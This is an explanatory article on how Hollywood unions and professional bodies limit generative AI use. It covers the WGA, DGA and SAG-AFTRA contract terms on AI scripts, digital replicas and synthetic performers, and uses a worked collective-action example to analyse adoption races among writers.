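# Union Contracts and Professional Rules That Limit the Use of AI

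## Why does holding back from AI take an agreement?

Labour unions and professional bodies have begun to set shared limits on how their members and their members' employers use artificial intelligence. Most of these limits cover generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Unions, which bargain for workers as a group, usually write their limits into contracts with employers. Bodies for lawyers and doctors put theirs into rules of conduct and ethical guidance. Hollywood's writers were among the early ones to bargain over AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, shortly before the Writers Guild of America was due to renegotiate its main contract, and AI became a factor in the guild's 2023 strike, according to its magazine, Written By. Actors, journalists and nurses have also bargained over AI.

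Writers can choose to work without AI, but they then have to compete with it. Hogan (2026), in *What the AI inquisition means for writers*, describes "trying to outwork AI to avoid being replaced". Hogan observes that the tools are legal, cheap and easy to get, and that without regulation, writers have taken to shaming one another. Shaming has little effect on a colleague who uses AI quietly and delivers sooner. In NYU Tandon's *Rivalry as a Craft*, an account of interviews with 25 writing professionals, a screenwriter said that letting AI do the work would make them "miserable inside", while a paralegal said that people who did not use it were "at a serious disadvantage". Anyone who believes both things is in an adoption race, in which each person or firm takes up AI because rivals may do so, though all might prefer that none did.

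### Three races

Such a race can occur between workers, between employers, or between a whole profession and outsiders who sell the same service. An agreement may stop one of these races without stopping the others.

Workers who hold back from AI compete with colleagues in the same trade who use it. *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025) reports a survey of 1,481 writers by Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that finds ghostwriters for clients. Excluding novelists, 61% used AI at least sometimes. The heaviest users, who used it daily and for six or more kinds of task, had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for those who rarely or never used it. Among freelancers and staff of small agencies, 25% of the heaviest users and 1% of nonusers said AI had raised their income. The agency concluded that nonusers were at risk of "being left behind".

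These figures do not establish that conclusion. Writers chose whether to answer, and part of the income gap reflects differences between trades, since 26% of content marketers were heavy users but only 2% of copy editors were. Well-paid writers may also have adopted AI sooner. But a race is driven by what people believe about their rivals, and an agency with a network of thousands of writers and editors was telling the trade that abstainers fall behind. (The agency will report the results of its second survey early in 2027, according to Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026).) Clients spread the same belief. Fortune (2026) profiled a ghostwriter named Johnson-Igra, who began reinventing the business in response to talk of faster and cheaper AI writing among customers in technology circles.

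Many people adopt AI for reasons other than competition. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald interviewed a screenwriter who had resisted AI until a publisher invited her to try an editing tool. She found that it sped up her work and kept using it. In the Gotham survey, 67% of respondents said they had decided for themselves to use AI, which is equally consistent with fearing rivals and with liking the tools.

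The other third said that managers had suggested AI (19%) or required it (14%). Those managers face competition too. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, quotes the publishing executive Keith Riegert as saying "you use AI or you die at this point". The novelist Tracy Chevalier explained the pressure on publishers when responding to a survey of British fiction, which University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* summarises. She said a novel made with AI needs no advance or royalties and arrives sooner. If it is cheaper to produce, she expects publishers "almost inevitably" to publish it. One small publisher, Bluemoose Books, has declared itself free of AI and plans to say so with a stamp on its covers. If too few readers care, it will bear the cost alone.

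Outsiders are harder to reach with an agreement. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 writers, designers and programmers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*. One freelance writer in Germany said that orders had dropped since AI arrived, and that many people on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, claimed to be writers when "all they do is just use AI". Some of the British novelists also said they were competing with a flood of AI-generated books. These sellers would keep using AI even if every established writer gave it up.

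### The general problem

Economists call this a collective action problem. A group fails to get a result that all its members want because each member does better by leaving the effort to the others. Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, one member's contribution changes the outcome too little to be worth the effort, and that member benefits from whatever the others achieve anyway. Olson concluded that large groups pursue a shared interest only when something compels members to contribute or gives contributors a separate reward. Unions with compulsory membership were among his main examples.

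The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey to examine this question. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a Newsweek report written after a hockey stick injured a player's brain. Another player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that everybody would wear one if the league insisted. According to Taipei Times (2005), players who skated without helmets almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted by secret ballot.

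Schelling turned the story into a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, the puzzle in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Everyone has the same two options, to hold back or not, and the same payoffs. Each person does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but gains when more of the others hold back. If enough people hold back together, they end up better off than if nobody did, even when the rest don't join them.

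### A worked example

In an invented example, k of 100 writers use AI. A writer who abstains earns 10 − 0.05k a year, and one who uses AI earns 13 − 0.05k. AI users earn 3 more because the tool increases their output. Each AI user also lowers every writer's income by 0.05, because the extra text pushes down fees.

| Writers using AI | An abstainer earns | A user earns | All 100 together earn |
|---|---|---|---|
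| 0 | 10 | – | 1,000 |
| 20 | 9 | 12 | 960 |
| 40 | 8 | 11 | 920 |
| 80 | 6 | 9 | 840 |
| 100 | – | 8 | 800 |

A writer who doesn't use AI earns 10 − 0.05k when k others do. If that writer switches, there are k + 1 users, and the writer earns 13 − 0.05(k + 1), or 12.95 − 0.05k. The gain is 2.95 however many others use AI, so every writer switches and earns 8, though each would have earned 10 if none had switched. Each switch costs the other 99 writers 0.05 each, or 4.95 in total. That is more than the switcher gains, so the group loses 2 with each switch.

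A promise to abstain changes none of these numbers. Suppose the writers agree on a penalty F for anyone caught using AI, and a user gets caught with probability p. Cheating still brings in 2.95 but now costs pF on average, so the penalty deters cheating when pF is greater than 2.95. If one cheat in ten gets caught, F has to exceed 29.5, almost three years' income for an honest writer. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed, to 14.75.

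AI use is hard to detect, at least in prose. In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, Friedman (2026) reports that an agent dropped an author after a publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The author provided 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the suspicion remained. Friedman argues that such documents prove very little, because a writer can use AI at any stage of revision.

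Wrongful accusations also weaken a penalty, because people who keep the rule can be punished too. If an abstainer has a chance q of being punished by mistake, the condition becomes (p − q)F greater than 2.95. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.05, F must exceed 59. Pangram's makers claim a false alarm about once in 10,000 texts, and at that rate the correction would hardly matter. But Hogan had to rewrite an essay that an editor said had been flagged as 20% AI, and lowered the score by making some sentences shorter and sloppier. One such case does not refute the claimed rate, but it shows that enforcement can create extra work for an honest writer.

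Agreements also rarely bind everybody. Suppose a share s of the 100 writers is bound and the rest use AI. There are then 100(1 − s) users, and each bound writer earns 10 − 5(1 − s). If 40% are bound, each of them earns 7, less than the 8 that everyone earns when all writers use AI. A writer who abstains forgoes a gain of 3, but each abstention raises every writer's earnings by 0.05, so 60 writers must abstain for the bound writers to break even. The share of the relevant work that an agreement binds is its coverage. In this example, bound writers gain from the agreement if coverage is above 60% and lose if it is below.

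Even above the threshold, outsiders earn more than the bound writers. They earn 11 to the bound writers' 8 at 60%, and 12.5 to their 9.5 at 90%. Schelling expected those inside such a coalition to be "resentful of the free riders", who profit from the restraint without sharing it. Each member would prefer that the coalition exist without them, so something has to hold it together. Schelling lists coercion, an enforceable contract, or a golden rule that people follow out of conscience.

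Reaching 60% could be hard in a scattered trade. Of the 1,190 writing professionals in the Gotham Ghostwriters survey, 806 worked freelance or in agencies of ten people or fewer. Kyi and colleagues point out that most freelancers cannot bargain collectively under laws such as the US National Labor Relations Act, because competition law treats them as separate businesses. If the hundred invented writers were split the same way, and an agreement could bind only the remaining third, the bound writers would earn about 6.7.

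The number of competitors may also change. Schelling gives the example of whaling, where if enough boats hunt without limit, no group of whalers gains by holding back, however large the group is. Suppose that for every writer who abstains, one newcomer arrives and sells AI text in that writer's place. The number of users then stays at 100 whatever the writers do, and the abstainers earn 5 when they could have earned 8. Even an agreement that covered every existing writer would not help them. This movement of work to people, firms or countries that an agreement does not bind is called leakage, and the outcome of the race with outsiders depends on it.

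### What the example leaves out

Its largest omission is the buyer, because the totals in the table count only writers. When an adopter's extra output pulls down fees, much of what the other writers lose goes to publishers, companies and readers as cheaper text. Adding those savings could reverse the conclusion. Chevalier, in comments published by the University of Cambridge, expects readers to buy cheap AI novels the way people buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones. Those readers presumably think the novels are worth the money. Buyers can also lose if the text has errors they cannot spot or if good writers leave the trade, but their interests won't necessarily match the writers'. Schelling said that the people organising a disciplined choice may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly", and that their problem is "not necessarily ours". In structure, a pact among writers to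 hold back from AI looks much like a pact among producers to hold back output.

The example also makes all the writers alike, but real writers differ. In the Gotham survey, 57% of the heaviest users called AI a positive force for the profession, compared with 3% of nonusers. Many of the enthusiasts would see no improvement in a world without AI, so an agreement would have to bind them against their will. The screenwriter who would be miserable letting AI do the work may need no agreement. If the misery outweighs 2.95, that writer abstains alone and accepts the loss. A premium for human work would have a similar effect, provided that buyers could tell which work was human. The Bluemoose stamp is roughly a bet on such a premium.

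If better tools raise the user's income from 13 − 0.05k to 15 − 0.05k, the gain from switching to AI grows to 4.95. But everyone now earns 10 if all use AI, the same as if none do, so the writers no longer have a financial reason to hold back. On these numbers, improving technology makes an agreement both harder to enforce and less worth having, unless the damage each user does to the others grows along with the benefit.

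### Contracts and professional rules

Union contracts and professional rules are both in wide use, and they bind different people. A union contract, or collective agreement, is a binding contract on pay and working conditions between a union and one or more employers, known as signatories. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains the screenwriters' contract on behalf of the major US studios and streaming services. Because rival studios accept the same terms together, none is put at a disadvantage against another signatory by complying. The contract also affects competition between workers, since a signatory that has agreed not to require its writers to use AI has one less way to set them against each other. A company that never signed has no obligations to the union under the contract.

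A professional rule applies to individual practitioners, whether they work in a large firm or alone. Its force depends on who issued it. A voluntary professional association, such as the American Bar Association, can publish ethical guidance on AI and expel members, but it cannot take away anyone's licence. A licensing regulator can discipline practitioners or end their right to practise. For US lawyers the regulator is a court or state bar, and for doctors it is a state medical board. Regulators often draw on an association's guidance when they write their rules, but the guidance becomes binding only when a regulator adopts it.

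In the invented example, the two bodies differ in the size of F. A practitioner expelled from a voluntary club might lose some standing and a few referrals. Suspension from practice for three years costs 30 in lost income, just above the 29.5 needed to deter cheating when one cheat in ten gets caught. A licence also keeps out many of the rivals that writers face on Fiverr, since nobody may practise law or medicine without one. It gives less protection against the software itself, because when a client takes a legal question straight to a chatbot, the regulator has no lawyer to discipline.

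## What do the screenwriters' and directors' contracts say about AI?

Film and television writers in the United States work under the Minimum Basic Agreement, which the Writers Guild of America (WGA) renegotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), usually every three years. The agreement gained its first article on generative AI in 2023, after a strike. On May 1, the day before the strike began, the WGA (2023) listed its proposals alongside the studios' responses. The guild proposed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that its output could not serve as source material, and that companies could not train AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

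AI took up one row of that sheet. The writers also wanted minimum staffing for writers' rooms and better payments from streaming. The guild valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at about $86 million.

The writers' strike lasted 148 days. The settlement is dated September 25, and writers could return to work two days later, according to DLA Piper (2023). The annotated text in the Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023) is 94 pages long, and about three of them cover AI.

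### The 2023 clauses

Article 72 of the memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2023) reached with the studios is three pages long and mostly concerns generative AI. Software for visual effects, or for analysis and operations, counts as "traditional AI", and companies can keep using it much as before.

The companies agreed that AI is not a person and therefore cannot be a "writer". So AI text is not "literary material", the contract's name for the scripts and stories that earn writers pay and credit. The rule is mainly about money, because a screenwriter's fee and credit depend on what existed before the job began. Someone who rewrites an existing script earns less than someone who starts from nothing, and may have to share the credit. If an AI draft counted as an existing script, any writer hired to fix one would be treated as a rewriter.

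Article 72 of the screenwriters' contract protects a writer's pay and credit when a company gives the writer unpublished AI text to base a script on. The company must disclose that AI produced the text. It cannot treat the text as "assigned material", which would lower the fee, or as "source material", which would affect the credit. The writer also remains eligible for separated rights, which the author of an original story keeps and which can bring payments for sequels.

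The word "unpublished" leaves a gap, because a company could put an AI story online and then commission a script from it as if it were adapting a book. The companies promised not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading" the rule, but the guild would have to prove that this was the purpose. If the cheap AI novels that Tracy Chevalier expects go on sale, a studio that adapts one will have an innocent explanation for using AI text.

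The duty to disclose is also narrower than the guild suggests. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of advice for members, says a company must disclose whenever it gives a writer material that AI generated or that incorporates AI output. Under Article 72, the company must disclose only if it also instructs the writer to use the text as the basis for a script. An executive who sends a writer AI-generated comments on a draft may not have to disclose anything.

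Companies may not require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts. They can still require writers to use AI that produces no script text, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent and must follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the finished work. If it consents, whatever the writer produces counts fully as literary material, so the writer loses no pay or credit.

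Under these terms, a writer who declines to use AI may lose work to another writer who uses it with the company's consent.

Article 72 also does not forbid a studio to generate a script and film it without hiring a writer. The guild's opening proposal would have ruled that out. This gap may not have mattered so far. *Written By* reported in 2025 that the guild had met every major studio individually and had seen no evidence that any of them was using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to work on AI drafts. But the guild depends on what studios choose to tell it and what its members notice, so hidden use is a problem for enforcement. Studios may also have had little use for AI scripts in 2025, regardless of the contract.

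### What a studio owes for rewriting an AI script

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a screenplay for a film costing $5 million or more, gives a writer only that screenplay, and offers the fee for a rewrite. The minimum fee for a rewrite is $46,152 for the year from May 2026, according to AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026).

Article 72 includes this case as an example. The studio owes the writer the $103,822 minimum for a full screenplay plus a $23,077 supplement for a screenplay written without assigned material, for a total of $126,899. WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) lists the same sum for an original screenplay, so the AI draft does not reduce the minimum the studio owes.

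| Minimum fee, May 2026 to May 2027 | Film costing $5 million or more | Cheaper film |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Page-one rewrite | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Original screenplay, owed to the first writer | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Gap between an ordinary rewrite and an original screenplay | $80,747 | $31,717 |

In 2026 the guild won a category called the page-one rewrite, for jobs in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. It applies only if the writer's contract uses the term. Even if a studio uses the term for a job replacing an AI draft, under Article 72 the writer is still the first writer and the studio still owes the higher fee.

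The studio would have saved more than the $80,747 gap, because employers also pay 27.75% on top of writers' earnings into the pension, health and parental leave funds. That brings the difference to about $103,000. If the studio later hires a second writer to rewrite the first writer's version, it pays that person the same rewrite fee as it would if no AI had been involved.

Television works the same way. If a company supplies an AI-generated story for a one-hour network prime-time episode and asks for a script, it must pay for both story and script. That costs at least $47,460, compared with $31,225 for the script alone.

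A studio can therefore generate as many AI drafts as it likes, to explore ideas or to show a director what a film might look like, but it can't use them to cut the minimum fee. Under the penalty in the invented example of the hundred writers, a cheat kept the gain from AI unless somebody caught them. This rule removes most of the gain, and a studio that complies openly has no reason to prefer an AI draft on price. The rule binds the more than 200 signatories listed in the 2026 contract, including Amazon Studios, Columbia Pictures and Paramount Pictures. Many of the others are small production companies.

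The protection is strongest for writers who earn the minimum. Established screenwriters negotiate higher fees, and Article 72 does not stop a studio from offering them less than usual because a draft already exists, as long as the offer stays above $126,899. For a writer who normally charges $400,000, most of the fee is still open to bargaining.

### Training on scripts, and the 2026 contract

The 2023 deal did not resolve one of the guild's three proposals, which was to bar companies from training AI on its members' scripts. In Article 72, the two sides recorded that the law was unsettled and reserved their rights. Writers who have kept certain rights in their work, or the guild on their behalf, can still argue that training AI on that work infringes those rights.

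Written By acknowledges a weakness in that claim, which is that the companies usually own the copyright in the scripts, so the writers depend on them to defend it. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, asking them to stop what it calls the theft of writers' work by AI developers. In October 2026 it joined briefs supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the guild's WGA advice page. If a studio sells an AI developer a licence to its scripts, there has been no theft, but the writers may get nothing.

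In their memorandum of April 4, 2026 for the next contract, the WGA and the studios kept all the AI terms of 2023 and added one paragraph on licensing scripts for AI training (WGA, 2026). A company that licenses scripts for this purpose must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask for a meeting, under a confidentiality agreement, to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

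The duty to notify applies only when several conditions hold together:

- The licence provides for payment to the company.
- The buyer is not affiliated with the company.
- The AI system is commercially available and open to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

A studio therefore owes the guild no notice under this paragraph if it trains a private model on its own library, or licenses its scripts to a sister company or to a supplier building a tool for the studio's internal use. The paragraph sets no deadline for notice, and because the duty arises when a company "grants a license", the guild may learn of a deal after the parties have signed it. The guild cannot block the licence, and the studio need not share the money. The writers won only notice and a discussion, whereas some unions have won a notice-and-bargain clause, which obliges an employer to tell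 the union about a new AI tool and negotiate before using it.

The guild again describes the paragraph more generously than its wording supports. According to the advice page, companies must give "written notice, including any remuneration for writers", but under the memorandum remuneration is only a topic for discussion at the meeting. A separate WGA summary of the deal extends the rule to films and series made from writers' scripts, whereas the paragraph refers only to "literary material". The difference could matter because a developer building a video generator would presumably want the films more than the scripts, and a studio that licensed only footage might argue that it owed no notice. The summary says that the memorandum prevails if the two conflict.

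### Did the guild get enough in 2026?

Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, the trade publication Screen Daily reported. Only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The absence of a strike this time may explain much of the drop. Members had to accept or reject the whole package, so the result is poor evidence of what they thought about its AI terms.

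Critics say the guild gained little on AI, and its own documents support that view. In May 2023 it asked for a ban on training AI with covered scripts. By September it had settled for the right to argue about training later. Three years later, it obtained notice of some licences. The gaps in the 2023 terms remain. For example, companies can still film an AI script without a writer. The contract runs until May 1, 2030, a year longer than usual, though the studios had pushed for a five-year term. Until then, the guild can ask each company for a meeting about AI at least twice a year, but the new paragraph gives it no right to reopen the terms if the technology makes them obsolete.

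The guild's summary covers AI in a single short paragraph and calls the health fund "a key focus" of the negotiations. The costs of the fund's in-network plan had risen 13% a year since 2019, and as the industry shrank, more writers relied on coverage they had earned earlier. The guild calculated that a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 in a year for the contributions on those earnings to pay for average care. The contract should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, with $280 million of it new money from the companies and most of the rest diverted from parental leave. Members will also pay higher premiums and deductibles from 2027, and they will need higher earnings to qualify.

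That choice seems defensible. The health fund was already short of money, nobody knew what a share of AI licence fees would be worth, and the studios would hardly have granted both without demanding much in return. The guild also kept the rule on rewrite fees, which probably helps a working screenwriter more than any notice about training. But the guild still gained little. A writer whose scripts end up in a training set still has no contractual right to payment for that use.

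### The directors' terms

The contract that members of the Directors Guild of America (DGA) ratified on June 23, 2023 bars studios from delegating their work to generative AI. The guild's members include assistant directors, stage managers and unit production managers as well as directors. The guild reached these terms, its first on AI, without striking, while the writers were still on strike at the time of the ratification. Less than two months before it, the same studios had offered the writers only meetings about AI. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* describes the contract as the first deal that any union negotiated on AI. The DGA (2023) reported that 87% voted in favour on a turnout of 41%, the highest number of votes in any of its ratifications.

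The directors renewed those terms in a four-year contract that began on July 1, 2026. The DGA (2026) says the contract also gives directors control over AI-generated footage and adds an employer-funded training programme in new skills. Its president, Christopher Nolan, said the guild's priorities going into the talks were the health plan, jobs and members' security as AI spreads. Like the writers, the directors put much of their effort into health funding.

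*Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a DGA handout for television directors, summarizes the new rule on control as "footage is footage". A director has the same creative rights over a scene whether a camera or a computer produced it, so a studio cannot shoot half an episode with a director and have its effects department generate the other half without one.

While negotiating a director's employment, studios must also disclose whether and how they will use AI on the project, according to TheWrap. A director who dislikes the plan can then ask for changes or more money, or turn the project down. The writers' disclosure comes at a less useful time because it is due when a company hands over AI text, perhaps after the writer has taken the job. Studios must also notify the guild if they license a director's work to train generative AI, the Miami Herald reported. The law firm Jackson Lewis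 describes that duty as covering commercial AI systems, so it may have some of the same gaps as the writers' version.

The writers' guild protected writers' pay, so a studio saves little by starting with an AI-generated draft. The directors' guild instead protected the director's position of authority, which costs a studio little if it was going to hire a director anyway. The terms that the directors' guild has described don't limit how much of a film AI may generate.

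The director of a film made largely with AI still has a job, but the assistant directors may have less work. If AI produces a battle scene that would have taken two weeks to shoot, they have two fewer weeks on set to organise. The studio has promised not to give an assistant director's duties to AI, but it's unclear how that promise helps if there is no shoot. The skills programme suggests that the guild expects its members to work with these tools rather than resist them. The extras and stunt performers would lose the same two weeks, and their protection depends on the actors' contract.

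## How do actors' contracts limit digital copies and AI-made performers?

AI threatens actors' work in two ways. A studio can make a digital replica of a real performer's voice or likeness and use it in scenes the performer never played. It can also use a synthetic performer, a character that looks like a human actor but copies no identifiable person. The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that a production company presented in 2025.

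A digital replica copies a real actor, so a contract can require the studio to ask that actor for permission. The software behind an AI-made performer such as Tilly Norwood has presumably learned from a great many performances, but no single actor can claim the face, so nobody can give or refuse permission to use it. Bargaining over its use therefore falls to whoever represents actors as a group. In the United States that is SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild–American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, which has about 160,000 members.

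SAG-AFTRA won its first detailed AI terms for film and television in 2023, after a 118-day strike, according to Above the Line. Of the members who voted, 78.33% accepted the settlement. Turnout was just over 38%, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Consent and pay for replicas

Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) with the studios, a studio must give an actor at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, or tell them at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The studio needs the actor's consent to make a digital replica, and again to use it in new footage, for which it must give a "reasonably specific description" of the use. The actor must sign or initial each consent separately, so that a studio cannot hide it among the contract's other terms.

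A producer may still refuse to hire an actor who declines to be scanned, according to *FAQs on AI*, SAG-AFTRA's guide for members to the 2023 terms. Because an actor who declines can lose the part to someone who agrees, the right to consent does little to stop actors from competing to accept replicas.

The pay rule does more to limit replicas. If a replica plays scenes the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the studio owes the actor's daily rate for each day the work would have taken. If a studio hires an actor for one day at $1,500 and then uses a replica for scenes that would have needed another four days, it owes $7,500, the same as if it had filmed the actor for all five days. The studio may still save on crew and sets, but not on the actor's pay. The actor also earns residuals, the payments performers receive when a film or programme goes to further markets. The writers'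 rule on AI drafts similarly removes the saving.

The studio estimates how many days the scenes would have taken. It must use objective criteria and act in good faith, but an actor who suspects the estimate is too low will need the union's help to dispute it. Actors on Schedule F, the terms for performers who earn a large flat fee for a film, get no extra pay for a replica.

If the studio wants to use the replica in a different film, it must get new consent and negotiate a separate fee, at no less than the minimum for a day's work. It usually cannot ask for this consent when it hires the actor, so it can't make the part conditional on letting it reuse the replica for years. The main exception is a planned series of films, such as a trilogy, where the studio can seek consent at the start if it describes how it will use the replica in each film.

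Extras have their own version of these rules. A studio may not use digital replicas, for example in a battle scene, to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract requires. It has more freedom once it meets that quota, and the rules exempt "tiling", which makes a crowd look larger by repeating footage of the same people.

Stunt performers have weaker protection. The rules on using replicas exempt feats that a human could not perform "without serious risk to life or health", and scenes in which nobody could recognise the performer. Studios were already using digital effects for such shots before generative AI. But many stunts are dangerous and don't show the performer's face, so studios could use the exemptions for more of them as the tools get cheaper.

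### What changed in 2026

The 2026 talks were much calmer. They began in February, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and ended in a deal on May 2, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Members ratified the deal in June with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported, but turnout was about 19% (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030.

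The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several new terms that correct wording from 2023. The old definition of a hired actor's replica required the actor's "physical participation", normally a scan. Studios can now build a replica from footage they shot for the film, so they could have argued that the rules did not apply to replicas made this way. The 2026 contract gives these "no scan" replicas the same protection.

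Another change narrows the meaning of "scripted". A studio doesn't need an actor's consent to alter a performance digitally if the result stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. Previously, a studio could in principle have shot a scene, rewritten the script, changed the actor's words to match and called the result "scripted". Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day of performing the scene.

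Actors can also have replicas of themselves made and license them to studios. The contract calls a replica "independently created" if the producer did not create it. Studios have needed the actor's consent to use such a replica since 2023, but the earlier contract set no minimum fee. The new contract requires them to pay at least the minimum for a day's work, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them. Without a minimum, an actor could undercut colleagues by licensing a replica for less than the union rate.

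In 2023 the union allowed studios to dub actors into other languages with replicas of their own voices, without their consent. For films and programmes that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027, studios will need the on-screen actor's consent. The German or Brazilian actor who would otherwise have dubbed the part has no say under the new rule, and loses the work if the original actor agrees.

A studio that sells an actor's digital replica as part of an asset sale stays responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to honour the same terms, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and may not unreasonably withhold approval.

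Some of the other additions are smaller. A studio must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor, but it does not have to offer that reason unprompted. It must also restrict access to replicas and make commercially reasonable efforts to protect them from copying. When studios license performances for AI training, the actors' union gets almost the same notice and right to a meeting as the writers' guild.

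### Replicas during a strike

A strike puts pressure on studios because filming stops. If studios had enough digital replicas of actors, they could finish some films during a strike. According to SAG-AFTRA, the 2023 terms kept an actor's consent valid during a strike if the actor had signed it beforehand, for the specific use it described.

Every such consent made a future strike a little less effective. The actor who signed kept the job and the fee, while a weaker strike would hurt the whole membership. Olson described this kind of problem in large groups, and asking members to think of the next strike would probably not have solved it.

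The 2026 contract bars a studio from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Earlier consent no longer allows the studio to use the replica in these cases. The rule protects the union's power to win later contracts, including their AI terms, because most of what it has won from the studios on AI depends on the possibility that actors will strike.

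The rule still lets studios alter footage in ways that need no consent, and use a replica for a dangerous stunt or a character in a mask. Film and television actors will also have to wait some years for the benefit. According to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, they gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030 in exchange for the deal.

### The test for synthetic performers

The strike rule covers only replicas, and synthetic performers have separate terms. In 2023 the studios agreed to notify the union if they used a synthetic performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise have played, and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The clause set no price, timetable or standard for deciding whether the use was justified. The union had not yet worked out who would receive the money if a studio paid.

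The 2026 contract, which shortens the name to "Synthetic", adds a test. It works in this order:

1. The studio asks whether the role is a human one that a person would otherwise play. Non-human characters, such as a dragon, fall outside the test.
2. If the role is human, the synthetic performer must bring "significant additional value" to the film.
3. The studio must show that value in comparison with a digital replica as well as with a live actor.
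4. The studio notifies the union and bargains on a fixed schedule.
5. If the studio breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

The most obvious reason a producer might give for using a synthetic performer is that a scene is too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the union would then ask why a replica of a real actor could not do it. A replica requires that actor's consent and earns them money. Comparing replicas with synthetic performers, Crabtree-Ireland added that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". This helps the union's case, because the producer will struggle to find much additional value in a synthetic performer if a replica can do nearly everything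 it can.

But the union and the studios never defined "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's sources. The studios also promised only that they "do not intend" to use synthetic performers without that value. An arbitrator could read this as a firm commitment, since the contract lets the union claim damages if the studios break it, but the studios' lawyers could dispute that reading.

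The definition of a synthetic performer has another gap because it excludes characters with a human voice. If a studio generates a character's face and body and hires an actor only to speak the lines, the contract covers the voice work, but the studio does not have to meet the test. The studio has then replaced an on-screen actor with a voice actor, who may work far fewer days.

If a producer puts an actor's name and a facial feature in a prompt, and the resulting character has a recognisable feature of that actor, such as their eyes, the studio must get the actor's consent and negotiate with them. A character that blends so many faces that none is recognisable is in the same category as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character.

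### The "Tilly tax"

SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for a simpler rule, under which a production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund as much as it would have paid an actor for the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter, because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical and studios avoid writing contract terms for technology without an established pattern of use.

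Advertisers had already accepted something close to the Tilly tax in their 2025 contract with SAG-AFTRA. The union says the contract includes provisions that "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers", and TheWrap treats them as the Tilly tax for commercials. An advertiser that uses a replica to generate a performance pays one and a half times the fee for a recording session, plus the usual fees for running the advertisement. It must also get consent before training AI on a performance, a requirement the film studios have not accepted. SAG-AFTRA (2025) reported that members approved the contract by 96.90% to 3.10%. The agreement makes the studios' objection less convincing because it showed that employers could set a price for synthetic performances before they became common.

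Suppose an actor would earn $20,000 for a role, and generating a synthetic performer would cost $2,000. With no rule, the studio would save $18,000 by using the synthetic performer. With a Tilly tax equal to the actor's pay, the synthetic performer would cost the studio $22,000, so it would use one only for creative reasons.

Under the 2026 contract, a studio that ignores the test keeps the $18,000 unless the union finds out and wins. If damages could never exceed the actor's $20,000, breaking the rule would be profitable on average unless the union had more than a 90% chance of doing both, so deterrence depends on the possibility of higher damages. If that chance were 30%, damages would need to exceed $60,000, three times the actor's pay, to deter the studio. Legal fees and delay would lower that figure somewhat.

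### Does a vague test deter studios?

Crabtree-Ireland argues that the vagueness of "significant additional value" helps actors. A studio doesn't know how an arbitrator will read the phrase or how large the damages might be, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". Crabtree-Ireland also expects notice, bargaining and possible arbitration to take about a month, which a production would have to fit around the schedules of its crew, locations and cast. Studios would have known exactly how to satisfy a precise definition, which might also have gone out of date long before 2030.

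The entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman told TheWrap that the process also lets the two sides discuss real projects as the technology develops, and could help them agree on more concrete terms in the next contract.

The same vagueness may help studios. A producer could argue that the money saved on a minor role paid for a better ending and so added value to the film. The uncertainty may also lead the union to settle for a modest payment, because if it loses a weak case in arbitration, other studios will copy what the winner did. A month's delay is a nuisance on a television episode but hardly matters to a studio that plans its films two years ahead.

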